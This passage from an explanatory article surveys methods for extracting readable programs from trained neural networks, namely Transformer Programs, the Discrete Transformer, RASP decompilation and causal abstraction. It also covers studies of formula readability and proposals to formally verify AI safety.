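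A person can run these programs in a debugger and follow every value, but 713 lines is a lot for a task that takes three steps in RASP. The programs are also often collections of rules of thumb. In a sorting program, one head attends to a 1 for early output positions and to a 4 for later ones. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 near the beginning. This approach sorts most short lists correctly, but a programmer would not recognise it as a sorting algorithm.

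Friedman and colleagues traced the problem mainly to training. When reversing lists of up to 16 tokens with 16 possible values, the network got only about 24 per cent of symbols right, although the short RASP program would have got them all right. They then set the attention heads by hand to match that program, chose the inputs of the feedforward block, and let training find the rest. Accuracy rose to 99.9 per cent in two of three runs and 80.8 per cent in the third. When they let training choose only the variables for the second head, accuracy was at most about 20 per cent. Ordinary transformers outperformed Transformer Programs on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

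The method did better on a language task, finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles. On a standard score with a maximum of 100, the Transformer Program reached 76.1 and an ordinary transformer 70.5, while labelling each word with its most common category gave 66.2. In the code, for example, a preposition such as "at" before a name favours a place over an organisation. Both networks were small and were trained on about 14,000 sentences, so the comparison is weak evidence about large language models.

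### Correct symbols and wrong answers

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 Transformer Programs and measured how often the complete answer was correct as well as each symbol, since one wrong symbol makes an answer wrong. The best program for listing tokens by frequency got 83 per cent of the symbols right but only 16 per cent of the complete answers. For adding numbers of one or two digits, the figures were 75 and 3 per cent. On six of the nine tasks, more than 95 per cent of complete answers were correct.

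Reading the code helped to fix one program, which counted how often each token occurs. It had answered every test input correctly, but a logic solver found that it returned 6 for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but 7 was missing from its list of possible outputs because no training example had required that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which gave correct answers for all 335,922 inputs in the range.

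Other errors were harder to fix. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the frequency program should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. At the second place, the program adds up a score for each possible answer:

| Contribution | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| From a head that counts the 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| From everything else | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The head counts the 4s correctly, but the weights attached to its count favour the wrong answer. This explains one mistake, but the whole program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feedforward components, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have recovered its algorithm.

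Discretisation also caused large losses in accuracy. Partway through training, one relaxed network got 90.5 per cent of additions completely right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2 per cent right. Continued annealing reduced the gap, but the network's own accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent by the end.

A 2025 variant by Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, called Adaptive Transformer Programs, changes the annealing and the attention heads to bring performance closer to that of ordinary transformers. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it and tested it on the frequency task, it got 65 per cent of symbols right, compared with 82 per cent for the original method. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son's own code might have done better. The Discrete Transformer also uses the variant's annealing method.

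### Numbers instead of categories

Transformer Programs are long partly because they describe each component case by case. Zhang and colleagues wanted formulas, which can replace many cases with one line. In the Discrete Transformer, each variable in the residual stream is a single number. The input is V0, and every component appends a new variable instead of changing an existing one, so no two features can overlap.

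A component chooses its inputs by

$$\mathbf{u} = S(W, \tau)\,\mathbf{h},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of variables, $W$ contains a score for each variable, and $S$ turns the scores into weights at temperature $\tau$. When annealing is complete, each input is exactly one variable.

An attention head can only copy one value, unchanged. It selects that value by comparing a variable at the current position with a variable at the current and earlier positions, taking into account the distance between them. Small feedforward networks called sub-MLPs, each normally with two inputs and one output, do all the arithmetic except the last step, a weighted sum of all the variables that gives the network's answer.

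Restricting each sub-MLP to two inputs keeps the symbolic regression problem small but limits what the network learns. In one test with two layers, networks with two inputs per sub-MLP failed to learn the parity of the last three bits, while networks with three inputs learned it almost exactly. Two sub-MLPs in successive layers could have combined two bits and then added the third, so the failure seems to come from training. On two simpler tasks, errors were several times larger with four inputs than with two.

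Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1. The function $S$ starts as Gumbel-softmax and gradually changes to a version of sparsemax, which can give an option a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, whereas softmax always leaves every option some weight. If $\mathbf{p}_{\text{soft}}$ and $\mathbf{p}_{\text{sparse}}$ are the two sets of weights, then

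$$\mathbf{p} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathbf{p}_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{p}_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{10 - \tau}{10 - 0.1}.$$

Halfway through the schedule, the temperature is 1 and sparsemax already has a 91 per cent share. Zhang and colleagues observed that the networks usually became accurate slightly before they settled on definite choices.

### From the network to Python

To extract a program, the software tests what each attention head does on validation data. It labels a head "fixed offset" if nearly all of the head's attention weight lies the same number of positions back, and "windowed maximum" or "windowed minimum" if the head consistently selects the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. These labels follow the distinction between location and content addressing in Neural Turing Machines.

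Some heads match neither pattern, but on this benchmark they could be left out because their outputs were negligible or no later component used them. Zhang and colleagues had to add new labels for two extra tasks, looking up a value by its key and averaging everything so far. The second task also needed attention that averages instead of copying. A new kind of task may therefore require people to devise new patterns to test for.

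PySR then fits a formula to the inputs and outputs of each sub-MLP. Finally, the software starts from the weighted sum that produces the answer, drops variables with very small weights, and replaces each remaining variable with its definition until only inputs are left.

The task of computing the parity of the last two bits shows the result. If $x$ is the current bit and $y$ the previous one, the extracted program contains these lines, slightly tidied:

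```
V0 = x
V1 = y
V2 = y
V3 = (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Two heads do the same job, and V3 has no obvious meaning. Expanding the brackets gives

$$V_3 = 3.57xy - 1.464x - 1.464y - 0.010.$$

Substituting this into the last line gives

$$\text{output} = 0.990x + 0.990y - 1.999xy + 0.006.$$

This is close to $x + y - 2xy$, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are slightly off because Zhang and colleagues printed them to two decimal places. The unrounded program has a typical error of about one millionth. The printed version gives 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014 for the four pairs of bits, which all round to the correct integers.

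The sub-MLP receives only four different input pairs in this task. An expression of the form $a + bx + cy + dxy$ can match any outputs at those four points, so the fit shows what the sub-MLP does with bits but not what it would do with other numbers.

Other programs are correct but hard to recognise. For a running total modulo 3, the printed code depends almost entirely on the sum $s$ of the previous answer and the new number. It simplifies to approximately

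$$0.90 + 0.16s - \frac{0.66}{s + 0.59} - \frac{0.56}{s - 2.53}.$$

For $s = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$, the only possible sums when both numbers are between 0 and 2, the formula gives values close to the correct 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. At $s = 5$, it gives about 1.4 instead of 2. MIPS, by contrast, had an operator for remainders and could write $(a + b) \bmod 3$.

Another limitation is that the code for running totals works only for lists of ten numbers. The network receives the ten inputs followed by the answers so far, and it calculates the next answer by adding the latest answer to the input nine positions back. The Python code contains this 9 as a fixed offset. The task is also easier than the one used with MIPS, because the previous total is already in the sequence and the network does not have to store it in a hidden state.

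### Results on the MIPS tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared their programs' accuracy with published scores for MIPS on 24 integer tasks, and added five tasks with continuous values. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct after rounding to the nearest integer.

| Type of task | Number | Perfect with MIPS | Perfect with the Discrete Transformer | Other results for the Discrete Transformer |
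|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 8 | 6 | 6 | binary division by 3: 0.67; motion in a magnetic field: 0.02 |
| Non-linear | 16 | 15 | 14 | balanced brackets: 0.98; binary addition: 0.99 |
| Continuous values | 5 | not applicable | not applicable | typical errors from 0.0000004 to 0.009 |

MIPS solved 21 of the integer tasks and the Discrete Transformer solved 20, with only MIPS solving binary addition. However, Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators cannot express, such as recognising palindromes. MIPS solved only about half of its original benchmark, so this selection is much easier than the full set.

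The four imperfect programs seem to result from poor training rather than poor extraction. For the magnetic field task, the network's average squared error during training was 112, and the program's typical error was 10.6, which is also about 112 when squared. The figures for the other three tasks agree almost as closely. In MIPS, by contrast, the failures came from extraction rather than training.

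The continuous tasks are a moving average, the height of a falling object, two other simple curves and a damped oscillator. MIPS cannot handle them because it looks only for bits and integers, whereas the Discrete Transformer calculates with decimal numbers throughout.

These networks had only one or two layers, with at most four heads per layer, and were trained on a million sequences of ten elements. Larger networks still solved the three tasks they were tested on, but often produced longer programs with duplicate components. With four layers, four heads and four sub-MLPs per layer, the programs had 78, 85 and 96 lines. A sparsity penalty on the final weights reduced them to 22, 42 and 34 lines. The restrictions may become a bigger problem on longer inputs, because a head copies only one value and a sub-MLP combines only two. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that combining information from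 many positions may take more layers as the sequence grows.

### Choosing which algorithm the network learns

The restrictions also allow researchers to steer the network towards a different algorithm. When the task is to output the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally copies the previous number $y$ and uses a sub-MLP to compute

$$\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For $x = 7$ and $y = 4$, this is 4 + 3 = 7. For $x = 2$ and $y = 4$, it is 4 + 0 = 4. Zhang and colleagues then trained a network without sub-MLPs. Its attention heads learned to find the larger number and copy it, so the extracted program used a windowed maximum and no arithmetic beyond the final weighted sum.

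They also changed the information available to a network that simulates a spring. Its usual rule is $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is the force and $y_t$ the position. When they hid the two previous positions, the network learned

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}.$$

The two rules are equivalent. Applying the usual rule to $y_{t-1}$ gives $y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}$, and substituting this into the rule for $y_t$ cancels $y_{t-2}$.

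In both cases, the researchers forced a different solution by removing what the usual one needed. This could help a scientist who wants a law expressed in particular measurements. It also means that an extracted program may depend as much on the architecture as on the data, so it is weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer would solve the same task.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small transformers that have the same design as GPT-2 and are trained in the usual way. The method rewrites the network as a program in a version of RASP, then removes the unnecessary parts.

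The rewriting gets around superposition by following each contribution separately. At the start, the residual stream is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. An attention head's score for a pair of positions therefore splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The token-with-token part depends only on the matrix

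$$A = E^\top Q^\top K E,$$

where $E$ contains the token vectors and $Q$ and $K$ are the head's weights. This matrix has one row for each possible token at the current position and one column for each possible token at the other. The directions in the residual stream disappear in the multiplication, so nobody has to find out what they mean.

Ordinary transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream by an amount that depends on its current values. Huang and colleagues must replace this amount with a constant to make the rewriting exact. If the replacement changes the network's behaviour too much, decompilation fails.

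The first version of the program can be very long, because information can reach the output through any combination of heads in successive layers. On the task of finding the most frequent token, a network with one layer and four heads became a program of 56 lines, while one with four layers and four heads per layer became 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues prune groups of lines in stages, using adjustable gates and a sparsity penalty, without writing out such a program in full. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "same token" or "one position earlier". This reduced both programs to three lines. Attention calculates the share of each token, and the program outputs the token with the largest share. For "abbc", the shares of a, b and c are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the output is b.

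The extracted programs can also reveal less obvious methods. One network learned which symbols may come next in a sequence of brackets nested at most four deep. Its attention averages over the sequence, so it obtains shares instead of counts. But each sequence contains exactly one start marker, which the network can use as a unit. In the program, another opening bracket is allowed if

$$\text{share of opening} - \text{share of closing} < 4 \times \text{share of start}.$$

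After a start marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the left side is 3/5 − 1/5 = 2/5 and the right side is 4/5. Two brackets are open, so another one is allowed.

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program and the network gave the same complete answer for at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained networks on sequences of up to about 50 tokens and compared them with the programs on sequences of up to 150. The next table shows how many tasks they could decompile, split by whether the best network also worked on the longer sequences.

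| Type of task | Worked on longer sequences | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as copying and sorting | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

This supports a conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which connected length generalisation with the existence of short RASP programs. Part of the pattern comes from the test itself, because a program had to match the network on long sequences even when the network's answers were wrong. When Huang and colleagues compared programs with networks only at lengths used in training, they could decompile only some of the networks that had failed.

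They have not applied the method to language models, which perform many tasks at once and usually encode positions differently from the networks they studied. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are too varied. A model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. The program they extracted for copying a list without repeated tokens is an induction head, which other researchers have found in language models.

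## How to tell whether an extracted program explains the network

An extracted program can be easy to read and still misdescribe the network it came from. Whether it explains the network depends on four questions:

- Can a person read it?
- Does it give the same outputs as the network on the inputs someone has tested?
- Does it give the same outputs on all possible inputs?
- Does it reach those outputs by the same steps?

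A program that meets one criterion for explaining a network may fail another. For example, a network's weights, written out as a long list of multiplications and additions, match the network in every respect, but nobody can follow them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers already know everything about a network at this level but lack a simpler description that is still true of it.

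### Same outputs, different steps

Agreement on test inputs is the easiest to check, because it only requires running the program and the network and comparing their outputs. Some methods extract a program using only the network's outputs. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (Morales and Sheppard, 2025) varies one input of a trained network at a time while holding the others fixed, uses a transformer to suggest formulas for the resulting curves, and then merges the formulas for the separate inputs into one. The final formula describes the function the network has learned, but not how the network computes it.

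Tests also miss rare errors, as they did with the Neural GPU's long carries. If a program and a network disagree on one input in a million, a test on 65,536 random inputs has about a 94 per cent chance of missing the disagreement. To show that the two agree on all inputs, researchers have to either try every input, which is possible only for small tasks, or find a proof like the one Cai and colleagues gave for their recursive networks.

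Even complete agreement on outputs leaves the steps open. These two programs add three numbers:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| First step | s = x + y | s = y + z |
| Second step | return s + z | return x + s |
| Value of s for the input 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Output for the input 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 |

The programs give the same outputs for all numbers, so testing outputs cannot show which one a network follows. Zhang and colleagues' two rules for the spring are equivalent in the same way.

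### Changing a value inside the network

A probe, like those van Breda and Acar used, might find $x + y$ in the activity of a group of neurons. But Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that finding the sum there does not explain how the network uses it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, change the neurons' activity instead. They illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher believes that a group of neurons $L$ stores $x + y$. The researcher runs the network on one input, copies the activity of $L$, and pastes it into a run on another input. This is called an interchange intervention. The researcher then does the same with the variable s in program A and compares the program's output with the network's.

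If the first input is 1, 2, 3 and the second is 4, 5, 6, program A replaces s = 3 with s = 9 and returns 9 + 3 = 12. The network's output depends on what $L$ really contains:

| Contents of $L$ | Output with 4, 5, 6 as second input | Output with 4, 5, 7 as second input |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$, which the network uses | 12 | 12 |
| $y + z$, which the network uses | 12 | 13 |
| $x + y$, which the network ignores | 6 | 6 |
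| the final total | 15 | 16 |

Geiger and colleagues use 4, 5, 6 in their example, but this input happens to give 12 for both programs. With 4, 5, 7 the outputs differ, so a researcher needs to try many pairs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. The hypothesis passes if

$$C^{\,s \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{\,L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for every first input $a$ and second input $a'$. Here $C$ is the program, $N$ is the network, and the arrow means that s or $L$ takes the value it has when the input is $a'$. The neurons that should store $z$ need the same test.

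The binary adder that MIPS extracted could be tested the same way. Suppose the first sum is 0 + 0 and the second is 1 + 1. After the first position, the second sum has a carry of 1. If the researcher copies this state into the first sum, the program outputs 0, 1, 0, …, which is 2 instead of 0. If the network's hidden state contains the carry, copying the hidden state from the second sum into the first should also make the network output 2.

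The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction. In its basic form, it assigns each variable of the program to a separate group of neurons, with a rule for translating the group's activity into the variable's value. The program is an abstraction of the network if every change to its variables has the same effect as the corresponding change to the neurons. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to variables that share neurons by first rewriting the network's activity in new coordinates, much as MIPS does with hidden states. They also show that comparing outputs is a special case, in which the program has no steps between its input and output.

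The program and the network rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the share of interventions on which the two agree, usually for a random sample of pairs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability of large networks as a search for approximate abstractions.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A program can solve the task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results in a tree. BERT got 88 per cent of new examples right, and interventions showed that it partly followed this tree. An LSTM got 46 per cent right and showed no sign of following it.

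Researchers can also use interventions to train a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen program would. The program then describes the network better, but people have to know the program beforehand.

### Many explanations for one network

A program that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as

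$$(x \text{ or } y) \text{ and not } (x \text{ and } y)$$

or

$$(x \text{ and not } y) \text{ or } (y \text{ and not } x).$$

They looked for explanations in two ways. In one, they took each part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, removed everything else, and kept the part if it still computed XOR perfectly. This left 85 circuits. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activity. The circuits allowed 45,543 complete labellings in total, an average of about 536 each.

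In the other, they started with two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could act as each intermediate gate. They found 159 assignments that passed every interchange intervention, with at least one for each formula, so the network contained "perfect" implementations of two different algorithms.

A neuron's activity often fits more than one logical function. Suppose it is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The neuron computes "or" if a researcher counts everything above 0.5 as true, but it computes "and" if the threshold is 1.5. Each neuron that can be interpreted in several ways multiplies the number of possible explanations of the network.

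Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments that passed all interventions rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The true counts may be higher, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the largest circuits. They also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone.

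The totals exaggerate the disagreement about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two places in a network as two explanations. Someone who only wants readable code may not care which neurons store a value. XOR is also an unusually weak test, because two bits have only four combinations, which give only 16 pairs for interventions. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to four gates, so a more demanding task may narrow the choice. However, both XOR formulas passed, and Méloux and colleagues counted 56 equivalent formulas for networks of a certain depth.

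They discuss several replies to their own result. A pragmatic one is that having several explanations is harmless if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply works for predicting what the network will do in familiar situations. It works less well for predicting what happens when the network is damaged or retrained, because programs with different steps may then give different answers.

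Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They see more promise in stricter tests that account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence. Their networks are tiny, so the problem could be smaller in language models, but they argue that anyone who expects this should show it.

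### What people can read

Researchers usually measure readability by counting the symbols in a formula. *GESR*, for example, counts the nodes in the formula's tree and treats a low number as a sign that people can interpret the result. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested this idea with an online survey. They received 334 responses from university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked for the approximate value of

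$$\frac{5x_1 + 1}{\cos(x_2 - 3.14)}$$

at $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 6.28$, which is −41. Others asked how a formula behaves when one variable changes, for example whether it is always defined.

Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence to get a score, and fitted a simple model to it:

$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\ell - 0.5n_o - 3.4n_f - 4.5n_c.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols, $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_f$ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic (such as sines and roots), and $n_c$ is the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. An extra symbol lowers the score by only 0.2 points, while putting a sine directly inside a cosine lowers it by 4.5 points, in addition to the reductions for the functions themselves.

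The model can rate a longer formula as easier. Compare two formulas with the same three functions:

| Formula | Symbols | Operations | Functions | Direct nestings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(\cos(\sqrt{x}))$ | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 57.6 |
| $\sin x + \sqrt{x}\cos x$ | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 64.8 |

The model explains only about half of the variation in the scores, and the formulas in the survey were short. The survey also tested whether people could calculate with a formula or describe its shape, not whether they understood why it might be true. Still, the survey is direct evidence that length alone is a poor measure of readability. When Virgolin and colleagues used the model instead of length to guide genetic programming, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate at comparable trade-offs and, in their view, easier to interpret.

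Experts may judge formulas differently from survey participants. In *SRBench++*, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2024) asked an infectious-disease specialist to assess formulas that predicted Covid-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York state. She rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5 for each formula, and the final score combined this rating with the formula's accuracy and length. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same competition, reports that uDSR came first with a score of 5.75, PySR sixth with 4.17 and a pretrained transformer last of eight with 2.72. One of uDSR's formulas was a plausible, nearly linear model with a single interaction between variables.

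This is weak evidence about readability. The only expert was a co-author, and she saw each formula's accuracy, length score and algorithm name before rating it. A high rating could therefore reflect a formula's accuracy instead of its readability. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that experts first have to decide what they consider interpretable, and that comparing many formulas is difficult. They also agree that length is an imperfect measure, since three nested functions can be harder to understand than a longer sum.

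Another approach measures how much explanation a formula needs. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) had one language model describe formulas from PySR in words. A second language model read only the description and tried to reconstruct the formula. If the reconstruction gave clearly different outputs on 200 test inputs, the first model wrote a more detailed description, up to five levels of detail. Reconstruction succeeded in 84 per cent of 250 runs. The correlation between a formula's length and the level of detail it needed was only 0.28, so length accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in that level.

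No people took part, and both language models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, so the result may partly reflect the models' mistakes. A description from which a reader can recover the exact coefficients may also be little more than the formula in words. However, the result does show that a description can be faithful to a bad formula, just as an extracted program can be faithful to a network that gives wrong answers. On one dataset, 90 per cent of the descriptions passed, although the formulas explained as little as 12 per cent of the variation in the data.

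None of these studies asked people to read code from a trained network. They also used single formulas, while a Transformer Program can have hundreds of lines.

### Proving properties instead of reading the code

Even if people cannot read an extracted program, they may still be able to prove something about it. Max Tegmark, a co-author of AI Feynman and MIPS, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro based a safety proposal on this idea in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want powerful AI systems to come with a mathematical proof that they meet requirements set by people. A neural network would first learn a task. Automated tools would then extract what it had learned as code, and other AI systems would search for a proof that the code meets the requirements. The Dafny proof for the MIPS adder is a small example of such a proof.

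The proposal avoids several of the difficulties above. If people run the extracted code instead of the network, the code doesn't have to follow the same steps as the network, and nobody has to read it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short, well-tested program can check it, so people don't need to trust the AI system that found it.

Anyone checking a program against requirements needs to state those requirements correctly. For a sorting program, they could require each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so they must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a comparable definition of a correct medical diagnosis, a helpful answer or an action that causes no harm. People use neural networks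 for these tasks because they cannot write down the rules.

Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Proving that a robot will not injure anyone would require an accurate mathematical description of the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby. He expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of such situations over short periods.

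One reply is to prove narrower properties that people can define. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, for example, hardware that runs an AI system only in approved places or only until a fixed date. Such limits don't show whether the system's answers are good, but they could limit the damage it does. They still depend on assumptions, such as that nobody can tamper with the hardware.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, respond by including an explicit description of the world in their method. Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The model can include uncertainty, so the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Because the description is explicit, other people can examine its assumptions, but the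 guarantee is only as reliable as the model, which is Dickson's main concern.

The proposal also depends on extraction working for much larger systems. MIPS solved about half of its small tasks, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program. If the extracted code is slower or less accurate than the network, people may keep running the network, which the proof does not cover.
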